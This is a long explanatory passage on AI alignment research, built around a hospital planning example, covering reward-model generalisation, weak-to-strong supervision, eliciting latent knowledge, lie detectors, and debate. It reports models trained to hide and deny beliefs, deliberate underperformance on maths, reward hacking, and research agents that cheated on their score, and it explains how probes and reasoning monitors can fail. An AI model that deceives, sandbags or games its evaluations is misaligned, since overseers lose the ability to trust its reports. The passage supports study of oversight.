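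Tests on language models show a related problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compares several reward models by training a policy against each and measuring how much the true reward improves. Some were accurate on answers from an existing dataset but inaccurate on answers the policy wrote. These were poor teachers and tended to cause reward hacking, where the policy learned to raise its score without improving its answers. A developer who checks a value model on old plans, or on another system's plans, may therefore learn little about how well the model will guide the current planner.

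### Two value models that fit every rating

Even a perfect fit to the ratings may leave open what the model has learned to value. Suppose that in every plan the board has rated, the percentage of patients who recovered was the same as the percentage who said they were satisfied. A value model that scores plans by recovery then fits the ratings exactly as well as one that scores them by satisfaction. So does any mixture of the two,

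score = *w* × recovery + (1 − *w*) × satisfaction,

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1.

The planning system now drafts two plans for which the two percentages diverge. One keeps patients comfortable with heavy sedation, which slows their recovery. The other makes them walk the day after surgery, which helps them heal even though they hate it.

| Plan | Recovered | Satisfied | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 0 |
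|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 88% | 88% | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Heavy sedation | 80% | 97% | 80 | 88.5 | 97 |
| Early walking | 93% | 60% | 93 | 76.5 | 60 |

Early walking beats heavy sedation only if *w* is above 0.74. For a hospital with 1,000 patients, the choice determines whether 130 more of them recover. Rating another 10,000 familiar plans would not narrow down *w*. Training will still produce some value of *w*, but for reasons unrelated to what the board wants. For example, satisfaction may be easier for the model to learn because every file contains a survey, while establishing recovery takes months of follow-up.

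The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar ambiguity in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The two concepts differ in some cases, but Carlsmith points out that they may still agree in the new cases that people actually encounter. Two people can both be honest in almost every situation they meet, even if they disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical act would be honest. The difference is a reason to be unsure how the second AI will behave, but it doesn't show that the AI will lie.

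The importance of a small error in a concept also depends on how the concept is used. Carlsmith suspects that sorting unfamiliar photographs into cats and other things requires less accuracy than creating the most cat-like image possible, because sorting doesn't push the concept to its extreme. Similarly, a value model that has learned satisfaction instead of recovery might work quite well when the board uses it to reject plans that leave patients both ill and miserable. But if the planner uses it to search for the plan with the highest score, it will choose heavy sedation.

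### Keeping the candidates and asking

Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of change *model splintering*. A finer description of the world replaces a coarse one and splits an old category into several new ones. The board's ratings were about patients who did well. The new plans divide that category into patients who recovered but were unhappy and patients who were happy but still ill. The old ratings don't show how to value either group.

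A category can also splinter when the system learns more about the world, even if it proposes no new kind of plan. For example, it might discover that some patients recorded as recovered will relapse within five years. The board has never had to decide whether a plan that produces many such recoveries is a success.

The proposed response is *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept beyond the setting where people first used it. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), an introduction to the idea, uses the term *value extrapolation* when the concept is a value, a preference or an agent's goal. A system can attempt this by keeping all the candidate values that fit the evidence, detecting plans that score differently under them, and asking people which value they meant. It can act cautiously until it gets an answer.

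In the example, the system would keep every value of *w* from 0 to 1 as a possibility. The familiar plan scores 88 whatever *w* is, so ratings of plans like it, however many, would not narrow the range. Heavy sedation scores anywhere from 80 to 97 and early walking from 60 to 93, so the system asks the board to choose between them. The answer shows whether *w* is above or below 0.74. If the system can find comparisons that halve the remaining range each time, ten answers will determine *w* to within about 0.001.

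*Concept Extrapolation* also treats retraining on new data during use as essential. The hospital therefore could not buy a finished value model and would have to keep answering questions for as long as the planner kept proposing new kinds of plan.

This seems a good way to handle a disagreement that somebody has anticipated. The example works because the hospital recorded both recovery and satisfaction. If nobody recorded what happened to patients sent to another city, the candidates might all leave out those patients' deaths, and they would then agree on a plan that they all overrate.

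The board must also be able to answer the question. It can choose between sedation and walking because the table shows the consequences of each. If the table omits a consequence, as the summary omitted the transfer clause, the board will give a confident wrong answer and the system will discard the right candidate. Sometimes no right answer exists yet. The members may never have considered how much discomfort a higher chance of recovery is worth, and their answer may depend on how the system words the question.

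Another difficulty is deciding how often the system should ask. Suppose 30 features of the rated plans always rose and fell together. In almost any unusual plan, some of them will diverge, so a system that asks about every divergence would ask constantly. To ask less often, it has to judge which divergences matter, and that judgement relies on the values it is uncertain about.

### What ensembles and uncertainty estimates add

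Real value models have no single unknown weight to vary, so a developer can train an *ensemble* as a rough substitute. This is a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting points. If the models disagree about a plan, the ratings they were trained on probably did not determine its score.

Some evidence from image and text classifiers supports using disagreement among models as a warning. When Jeon and colleagues trained 20 small models from different starting points, the models' accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so models that were about equally accurate on familiar data had evidently learned different things.

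Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same ratings are likely to share the raters' mistakes. If each model's error has a standard deviation σ and any two errors have a correlation ρ, the average of *k* models has an error with variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*).

Suppose σ is 10 lives. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 7.7, and adding more models can't reduce it below 7.1. With a correlation of 0.9, five models reduce it only to 9.6. The board could instead use the lowest score any model gives. That protects the board from a plan that only some of the models overrate, but a hard search can still find a plan they all overrate.

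A developer can also train a model to estimate when another model is likely to be right. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes classifiers that predict whether a strong language model can answer a question correctly. The researchers trained one classifier only on ARC, a set of science questions, and found that it worked to some extent on other subjects, including reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. Such estimates are useful, but because they are learned from data, they are subject to the same distribution shift as the value model they are supposed to check, and may be overconfident on the same plans.

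### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Ensembles and questions can show where the ratings become unreliable. A more ambitious hope is that a value model will judge correctly even there. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than those labels.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) explains why this might be possible. A model that can write complicated code probably has some idea whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only needs to indicate that the model should report this, not teach it how to tell. If the supervisor's labels are mostly right, the strong model might learn the intended task and not the mistakes.

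No superhuman model was available for the experiment, so Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gives the ceiling. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

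PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 90 per cent, a student that reaches 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that falls to 57 per cent has a PGR of −0.1.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 sets of language tasks, students almost always outperformed their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. In chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, and for a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share.

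The worst results came from reward modelling, the task closest to judging plans. Burns and colleagues used the comparisons OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, and students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling. If the supervisor predicted people's preferences 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling was 75 per cent, the student would reach about 61.5 per cent. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

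Rewarding the student during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels, raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that supervised it, improved results in chess but not in early tests on reward modelling.

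The main danger is that the student learns to imitate its supervisor. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy every error and recover none of the performance gap. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding that point requires the correct answers. Encouragingly, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did.

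Burns and colleagues warn that the experiment may be easier than the real problem. Their student models' training data already included much text by people who could do these tasks, whereas no such text exists for superhuman tasks. Future models will also probably represent human judgement very well, which makes it easier for them to predict the human's answer instead of the right one.

### When the student does better, and when it does worse

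Later work has studied when a student can outperform its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces the gain to examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can recognise, and a hard one, which only the student can. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly. The student learns the hard pattern from the labelled examples and can then judge cases where only the hard pattern appears.

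Suppose a board recognises good infection control by an obvious sign, such as more handwashing, and the same plans also reduce crowding, which the board does not notice. A stronger model could learn from the board's ratings that reduced crowding is a good sign, and then recognise a good plan that doesn't mention handwashing. But the recovery and satisfaction example has the same structure. If an easy pattern and a hard one always occur together, a model can learn both, and the labels do not show which should count when they conflict. Overlap can therefore help a model generalise beyond its supervisor's judgement, but it does not ensure that the model generalises correctly.

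Mathematical results also point to limits. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed small image networks and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects the supervisor's labels early in training but can lose the gain if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that make its success depend on an accurate and well-calibrated supervisor, meaning one whose confidence matches how often it is right. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, within its framework, training on a supervisor's biased labels does not in general approach the right answer, even as the data grow without limit.

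In the hospital, the supervisor faces unfamiliar cases too, a problem these studies mostly leave out. Jeon and colleagues tested this by training a supervisor on ordinary photographs and having it label photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways. On 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor (a negative PGR), so using a strong model did not automatically make up for a supervisor labeling unfamiliar cases.

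Their remedy uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. It starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, then adjusts the weights. The method usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without any label identifying that supervisor. On preference tasks, including one where supervisors trained to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness, it did 33 per cent better than the best alternative. A hospital could use the same idea to identify which board members judge unfamiliar plans well.

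AI agents achieved the highest reported PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict people's preferences between chatbot answers, using labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Some of the test questions came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, reward-model benchmarks that differed from the training data. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five more days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97.

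This is a large gain on the kind of task where Burns and colleagues had found the least improvement. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, after the researchers adjusted its settings but not the method. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the programming results worse.

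However, the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time. That score depends on the correct labels, which nobody has for a superhuman plan. The study therefore shows that good training methods exist for these models and that agents can find them when they can measure success, but not that a developer without the correct labels could recognise a good method. The optimiser's curse also applies to the winning method, although the results on mathematics suggest that much of the gain was real.

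The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's training system. The method estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong and combines this with the strong model's preference. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the result by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. The strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting those preferences was too crude. They tested only one method at this scale.

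### Do capabilities or values generalise further?

These results leave open whether a system's grasp of what people want will keep up with its skill at planning. Yudkowsky argues in points 21 and 22 of his list that capabilities generalise further. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. Training does not correct a wrong goal in the same way if that goal leads to good scores on the training cases.

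A planner that is wrong about how sedation affects breathing will make bad predictions about patients, but one that optimizes for satisfaction instead of recovery can predict everything correctly. Improving the second planner's predictions will therefore never bring it closer to the board's view.

Yudkowsky also thinks that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, which explains why skills learned in one setting work in others, but that human values have no such core for training to find. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it produced minds that could eventually reach the Moon. But people did not adopt the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception.

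People who expect values to generalise at least as far as capabilities can answer that AI models begin with concepts our ancestors lacked. Carlsmith points out that evolution could not make our ancestors care about reproductive fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn from human writing what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before anyone trains them to behave well. Burns and colleagues similarly hope that labels need only bring out what the strong model already knows. If judging a result is also easier than achieving it, as Leike claims, a value model might stay reliable on plans it could not have produced.

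Carlsmith acknowledges that knowing what people mean by a word is different from acting on it. This is a serious objection for a planner, which might understand the board's wishes perfectly and pursue something else. A separate value model does not have to pursue anything, but it may contain an accurate concept of recovery while its score still depends on satisfaction, because the ratings did not distinguish the two.

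Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides. He accepts that future systems may have strange motives, and that even slightly wrong values could lead to a worthless future if a system optimised the long-term outcome extremely hard. But he thinks people should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, a goal that leaves more room for error. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they are reliable enough for many uses, including on pictures unlike those they learned from. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares show that generalisation will be imperfect, but not that it will fail badly in the cases that matter.

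He also questions how large the shift has to be. Developers could increase a system's intelligence while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at that level, and only then give it more important work. For the hospital, this would mean moving from rotas to ward layouts to admission policy, and collecting new ratings at each stage. Each step would be smaller, although the last one would still involve plans that nobody had rated.

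Carlsmith's optimism is limited. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems whose motives nobody understands, and he worries about systems that behave well in tests to mislead the testers. His argument that there is more room for error in refusing bad actions also helps the board less with ranking plans, because a search for the highest score tends to pick plans that the value model overrates.

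The evidence so far does not clearly favour either side. Burns and colleagues' students recovered far more of the gap on language tasks than on predicting preferences, which fits Yudkowsky's claim. But they also did badly at chess, a test of skill, when the gap was large. Anthropic's agents produced better methods for learning preferences, but some of them also cheated. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. It applied its skill to a new kind of research without adopting the researchers' purpose. However, the researchers had scored the agents only on the result, and they caught and disqualified these entries.

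Carlsmith also complains that people count strange behaviour by AI systems as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy. He suggests training systems on one range of choices and measuring how they behave on another.

A hospital version of the test could use old plans whose results are now known. Researchers would train one model to predict the consequences of plans and another to judge how good those consequences are, using only plans from before a certain year. They would then calculate each model's generalisation gap on later plans, from the most familiar to the strangest. If the judging model's gap grew faster than the predicting model's, that would support Yudkowsky. The judgements would have to come from people who had seen all the consequences, because otherwise a model that predicted the raters' mistakes would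 appear to generalise well. The test could cover only plans that some hospital has carried out, so applying its result to a superhuman planner's proposals would still require extrapolation.

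## What if the system knows something its evaluators do not?

A planner may already have worked out consequences that its evaluators would otherwise discover years later. For example, while drafting the hospital's plan, the system may have estimated how many of the 40 transferred patients would survive the journey. *Latent knowledge* is what a model represents internally about a plan's consequences but does not report. If the board could access this knowledge, it would have much less to predict for itself.

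### Paying an agent to be original

Plagiarism is a simple example of what Christiano called the *informed oversight problem* in 2016. Suppose an overseer trains an agent to produce original paintings. An overseer who has never seen the source can't tell from the painting that it was copied, so a copy gets the same reward as an original, and training favours copying whenever copying is easier. If the agent looked up the source, a record of its searches would expose the copying. If it memorised the source during training, the overseer would have to find the evidence among the millions of numbers that make up the agent.

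A cleverer overseer does not necessarily do better. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that the overseer has to estimate an action's value as well as the agent can, but the agent may have relied on thoughts the overseer never had. Suppose the agent solves a huge sudoku that has many solutions, but submits only ten digits from its solution. The overseer can find solutions of her own, but hardly any will contain those ten digits, so she can't tell whether the agent's digits belong to a solution.

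According to a comment on the Arbital entry, the overseer can easily reward the agent for handing over the rest of the grid, but there is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message or that a plan has no harmful side effects. The overseer therefore needs a way to get the arguments *against* an action from the agent that chose it.

One idea is to reward the agent for explaining itself. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders examines a version suggested by Christiano, in which the reward is the overseer's rating of the action plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. Suppose the overseer gives an original painting 7 points, a copy 9 if she doesn't know it is one, and a copy 2 if she does. Explaining an original earns a bonus of 1, and admitting to a copy earns a bonus of 4. The original then earns 8 in total and an admitted copy earns 6,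 but a concealed copy earns 9. If the bonus for admitting to a copy is raised to 10, an admitted copy earns 12, so the agent does best by copying and admitting it. Changing this bonus can't make the original the best choice, because a concealed copy still earns 9 and the original only 8.

Saunders proposes that the overseer should rate each painting before reading its explanation, but with all earlier explanations in mind, and give a bonus only for information that is new to her. With the smaller bonus, the first copy that the system admits to earns 9 + 4 = 13. The overseer can then recognize that kind of copy, so the next one earns 2 and no bonus, and originals become the better choice.

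This repair works only if the overseer can learn to recognise a whole class of tricks from the system's explanation of one. Saunders acknowledges that some deceptive actions may have no explanation that general. An agent may also learn a trick some time before it can explain it, and until then the overseer would see nothing wrong. A hospital board using the scheme would have to read the system's explanation of the first plan that used each kind of trick and then reject the plan, even though training had just rewarded the system for proposing it.

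### The diamond and the camera

If evaluators could directly read what the agent knows, they would not have to reward it for confessing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies how to train a model to report what it knows. Its example is an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate. People can see inside the vault only through a camera.

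The AI has two main parts, a *predictor* and a *planner*. The predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos to train a reward model. The planner searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted video the reward model scores highest. Because nobody has to understand the actions, the system can use plans that no person could have devised.

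In the version in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and walks out with the real one. The AI guarding the diamond is not fooled, but helping the thief earns it the same rating as stopping him. Extra cameras might solve the problem for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

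The predictor must represent the photograph in some form, because otherwise it would predict a video of an empty pedestal. So Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can easily tell what happened. Two quite different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's representation of the room and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

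| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI stops the thief | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| The thief tapes up a crooked photograph | An obvious photograph | "No" | "No" |
| The thief tapes up a perfect photograph | What looks like the diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

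The training data contain only scenes like the first three, on which the reporters give identical answers. The reporters therefore fit the data equally well, as recovery and satisfaction did in the hospital's ratings. Any mistakes by the people labelling the scenes would make the simulator fit better.

Evaluators deliberately ask the reporter a simple question. In the discussion of ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra explained that the theft may use technology far beyond human understanding, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone. A hospital board could likewise ask "Do more of the transferred patients die?" without understanding the medicine.

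But even an honest reporter can pass on only what the predictor has worked out. A predictor of the hospital's own survival rate has to represent the departure of 40 very ill patients, but not whether they survive the journey, because deaths after they leave don't count toward that rate. Christiano and colleagues list a fact's relevance to the training task as one sign that a model "knows" it. The board would therefore do better with a predictor trained on death records for the whole region, which could not predict well without working out whether the patients survive.

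### Two training strategies and how they fail

Christiano and colleagues use a game to look for a way to train the direct translator. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a possible predictor for which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. One such case is enough to defeat the strategy. To keep these cases simple, they picture both the predictor and the human as *Bayes nets*, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's has a variable for what is at each point in space.

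In one strategy, a trusted person operates the vault herself and tries to fool other people who are watching. She knows whether she has taken the diamond, so she can label the video correctly even when they would get it wrong. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and she uses one of them. An observer who thinks of three at random has a 3 per cent chance of including the one she used. A reporter that predicts the observer's beliefs will usually give the wrong answer and lose marks, while the direct translator will not.

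The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a person thorough enough to check all 100 weaknesses. This reporter detects the operator's tricks as well as the translator does, so training does not favour the translator. Later, the vault's AI tampers with the camera by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person has discovered. The simulated person finds nothing wrong, so the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues think AI assistance for the operator, such as debate between models, would not remove the difficulty in the worst case. The predictor might still learn things more efficiently than any process people can follow, leaving some tricks that even an assisted operator could not recognise.

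A second strategy penalises complicated reporters, which selects the translator if it is simpler than the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator needs only rules for finding a few human concepts in the predictor.

The penalty can fail because the simulator's size depends on the human's model of the world, while the translator's depends on the predictor's. Suppose the simulator needs 10 million parameters and the translator needs one parameter for every 1,000 variables in the predictor. With a billion variables, the translator needs only a million parameters, so the penalty favors it. With 100 billion, it needs 100 million, and the penalty favors the simulator. A predictor that represents the world atom by atom is an extreme example. Christiano and colleagues admit that this isn't very realistic, but point out that existing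 networks are already complex enough inside that translating them might be hard.

They think penalising computing time is more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator can reuse that work, while the simulator has to work through the human's view of the scene from scratch. The penalty fails if human reasoning about the training scenes takes little computing time to simulate, but they could not rule out a set of scenes that would take long enough for it to work.

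### Why plan for the worst case?

Many people who are optimistic about alignment think that training a model to answer easy questions will in practice make it answer hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe their view as being that the counterexample "will never really come up". Real networks are not Bayes nets, and because language models get their concepts from human writing, translating their knowledge into human terms may be the easy option.

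Christiano and colleagues answer that a method that works for systems at the human level might stop working soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another. The failure could also be hard to anticipate, because in the vault example a reporter that has begun to deceive people gives the same reassuring answers as one that has not. They also argue that researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time one experiment takes, and can study failures that existing models are too weak to show. They would find it strange if a strategy worked on messy real predictors but failed on one as simple as a Bayes net.

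These are good reasons for some people to work on the worst case, and the two reporters show that correct answers to easy questions cannot prove that a model will be honest about hard ones. But a hospital board can't work out how likely it is to get a bad reporter just from knowing that one is possible. Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. A later review posted under ARC's announcement described the problem as still open.

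### Models trained to keep a secret

To test how well elicitation works on real models, researchers need cases where they already know what the model is hiding. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt. The researchers recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal states.

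Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues followed with a larger study in October 2025, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, which used three kinds of secret. One was again a word. Another was a coded instruction in the prompt, which the model obeyed but would not reveal. The third was the user's gender, which the model used when giving advice but denied knowing. A smaller model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret, much as a board has to question a system more capable than itself.

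The best methods were simple. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or they had the model write the user's side of the conversation. With these methods, the auditor identified the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time, but did much worse with the secret word. Information from the models' internal states usually helped too, but less. A model doesn't need to use the secret when it refuses to answer, so the secret may not be present in its internal states then.

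The auditor had a large advantage over a hospital board because the researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. A board that already suspected the transfer clause could ask about it directly. The researchers also trained each secret into the model in a single round, and they warn that knowledge acquired in more ordinary ways may be spread more widely through a model and harder to extract.

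Such models may also not believe what they are supposed to be hiding. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested the model trained to treat its user as female and found that it still assumed a male user 23 per cent of the time in new situations. Across seven families of models built for this kind of research, they found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were meant to conceal. If a method fails to uncover a hidden belief in such a model, the model may not have had one.

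### Lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 models of their own and checked that the hidden belief affected behaviour outside the training examples. For instance, a model that secretly takes its user to be female should use the feminine verb form when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French. The newer of their two base models showed the intended gender in 78 per cent of such cases and the older one in 60 per cent. Models trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94 per cent of new problems.

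The researchers then tried to detect when these models were lying about their hidden beliefs. Two of their detectors were *probes*, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For a third, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its answer and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of its replies. For comparison, they ran the same detectors on ordinary models prompted to lie about trivia. The scores are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

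| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reading the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe reading the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Pattern of replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold the detectors used to separate lies from honest answers. The first probe still scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 75 per cent of the time. Someone with examples of the model's lies could set a better threshold, but a board would not have such examples.

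Suppose 5 of a planner's 100 answers to the board are lies, and a detector correctly classifies 65 per cent of the lies and 65 per cent of the honest answers. It would flag about 36 answers, of which only about three would be lies. The best balanced accuracy that any probe of this kind reached on one of the largest models was 91 per cent. If the detector classified 91 per cent of each group correctly, it would flag about 13 answers, four or five of them lies. That could help in deciding which parts of a plan to investigate, but a board would want much more confidence before accepting a plan because the detector had passed it.

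When Cooney and colleagues repeated a study that had reported catching at least 96 per cent of lies with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, they found that its code set the threshold incorrectly. Correcting the error lowered the detection rate to 73 per cent. All their detectors worked better on more capable models, in tests on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. If that trend continued, latent knowledge would become easier to read as planners improved. But the trend was measured only on lies told on instruction, and none of the models had been trained to evade the detectors.

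Tests of this kind are also circular in a way that better engineering cannot fix. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first show what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on models whose lies someone can already expose another way.

### Honesty training and stated reasoning

Developers can also train a model to be honest instead of trying to detect its lies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used censored models so that the researchers did not have to implant a secret for the experiment. Asking such a model whether its previous answer was truthful was a strong method of detecting lies. The researchers then fine-tuned two models on examples that encouraged them to confess and disclose hidden information. An 8-billion-parameter model became better at classifying its own answers, but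 a 32-billion-parameter one did not. Probes were again an alternative that took little compute.

Honesty training has the same weakness as the vault's reporter. People can label an answer as honest only if they know the truth, so the training rewards a model for saying what well-informed people believe as much as for saying what it knows. To address this, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it the quality each time, and then asking it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. The model might then keep improving beyond the best evaluator in its training. But the same data would also fit a model that had learned to predict what an increasingly thorough person would believe, which is the reporter that defeated the operator strategy.

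Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which evaluators can read without a probe. Cooney and colleagues gave another language model the reasoning and answers of their 13 trained models, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. One of the trained models, asked about its user's gender, reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny it, and then did so. The score was high partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They also had not asked the models to disguise their reasoning, and they warn that more capable models may be able to. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the stated reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

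The hospital board would have an excellent reason to reject the plan if the system's written reasoning mentioned moving dying patients to raise the survival rate. Finding no such mention would be a much weaker reason to accept the plan, because the system could have reached it through internal computation that it never put into words.

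## Can AI assistance make weak evaluators good enough?

Evaluators who cannot access the planner's knowledge can still ask another AI system to look for faults in the plan. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the supervised system outperforms its supervisor. Many of these methods assume that judging the help is easier than judging the work, as it is when somebody points out a bug in a program. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) spell out this assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

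### Four kinds of help for the hospital board

The simplest kind of help is a *model-written critique*, in which a second model reads the plan and lists its faults, citing a passage for each. For example, it might cite the transfer clause on page 212, which the board can check in a minute.

*Recursive reward modelling* trains assistants to help people evaluate harder tasks. Developers start with tasks that people can judge unaided, such as extracting deaths from another hospital's records, and train an assistant for each on people's ratings. The board then rates whole plans with the assistants' help, and the developers use these ratings to train the planner. A planner trained this way might later help people judge something harder, such as a plan for every hospital in the region. However, an assistant's errors can carry over into the ratings used to train the planner. If the assistant that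 reads death records leaves out patients who died on the journey, the board's ratings won't account for those deaths.

*Decomposition* splits the question into parts. The board can't tell whether the plan saves lives, but someone can find out how many patients it moves (40), how many of them would have died at the original hospital (20), and how many more die because of the journey (5). *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as *factored cognition*, in which a person divides a hard task into pieces that each take a manageable amount of time. In *iterated amplification*, a model answers the smaller questions, a person combines the answers, and developers train the model on the result. The model can then answer the large question directly, and that question can become one part of an even larger one.

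In *debate*, two models argue before a judge, and training rewards the winner. One model points out that the survival rate would rise to 96.9 per cent. Its opponent replies that the sickest patients would have left. The first model claims that the other hospital will treat them at least as well, and the opponent produces records showing that 25 of 40 such patients would die there, compared with 20 here. The judge now has to check only those records, not the rest of the plan.

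### What debate could achieve in theory

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and based it on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that claim holds, honesty is the best way to win, even for debaters who don't care about the truth.

They support the idea with an analogy to complexity theory. A judge who receives an answer with a proof that is quick to check can settle questions in NP. If an opponent may reply, the judge can also settle whether some answer survives every possible objection. Each further exchange lets the judge settle questions with another layer of answers and objections. When the number of statements can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, the judge can settle any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.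 PSPACE contains NP and co-NP, as well as the problem of deciding who will win many kinds of long game.

This would make it feasible for the board to answer its hardest question, which is whether a plan has harmful side effects. There may be no piece of evidence the board could check to confirm that a plan has none, but if it does have one, a debater can name it.

A debate can be short even when the full argument is very long. Suppose one debater claims that the plan would lead to 3,000 deaths across 1,024 wards. It must split that total into a figure for each half of the wards. If the total is false, at least one of the two figures is false, so the opponent picks a false one and asks for it to be split again. After ten rounds they are arguing about one ward, and the judge checks its records.

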